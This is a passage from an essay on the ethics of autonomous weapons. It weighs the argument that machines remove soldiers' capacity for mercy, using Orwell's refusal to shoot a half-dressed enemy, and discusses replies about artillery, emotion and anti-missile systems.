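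Their main example comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. He once saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, and the law allowed him to shoot this one. He didn't shoot, partly because a man holding up his trousers seemed too much like Orwell himself.

An autonomous weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky say that if armies replaced soldiers with such weapons, wars could come to involve all the force the law permits, all the time. They also think that dignity requires an open future, which soldiers facing a machine lack because they can't hope for the last-minute change of heart that a human enemy might have.

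This reverses the reasoning behind Auto GCAS. When a pilot's command departs from the plan to get home, it is usually a mistake, and the pilot is glad afterwards that the machine corrected it. Orwell's decision to hold fire also departed from his plan, but he had a reason, because he had seen that the man was holding up his trousers. A machine that carried out his standing intention to shoot fascists would have overridden the better decision. The weapon that Galliott and Scholz propose, which refuses to fire on protected symbols, would not have spared the man either, since he displayed none.

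One objection is that soldiers' emotions also lead them to kill people they should spare. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that their argument is about choice and doesn't depend on soldiers being compassionate. That avoids the objection, but if all that matters is that the outcome is open, a soldier who spares people on a whim is as valuable as Orwell. It is then hard to see why civilians should accept more deaths for the sake of whims.

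They accept that autonomous weapons that greatly reduced suffering could still be justified, and that their argument would weaken if engineers built weapons that sometimes held back, as people do. They see few signs that states plan to build weapons that hold back.

Artillery is a further difficulty, because a gunner who shells a barracks ten miles away never sees whether anybody is holding up his trousers. Heller uses a similar case, in which soldiers fire into an area without knowing who is there, to argue that autonomous weapons are nothing new. Schwarz and Renic answer that those soldiers still understand what it means to kill a person, and that programming a weapon beforehand isn't the same as deciding to kill in the moment. This is true, but understanding alone doesn't give the people in the barracks the kind of mercy Orwell showed. The gunner could refuse to fire, but a commander could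 also refuse to launch an autonomous weapon.

The argument is therefore strongest where a machine would replace someone who can see the person about to die, such as a sentry or an infantry soldier. It barely applies to a system that shoots down missiles. Weapons that target tanks fall in between, because a soldier can seldom see the crew but may notice that they have stopped fighting.
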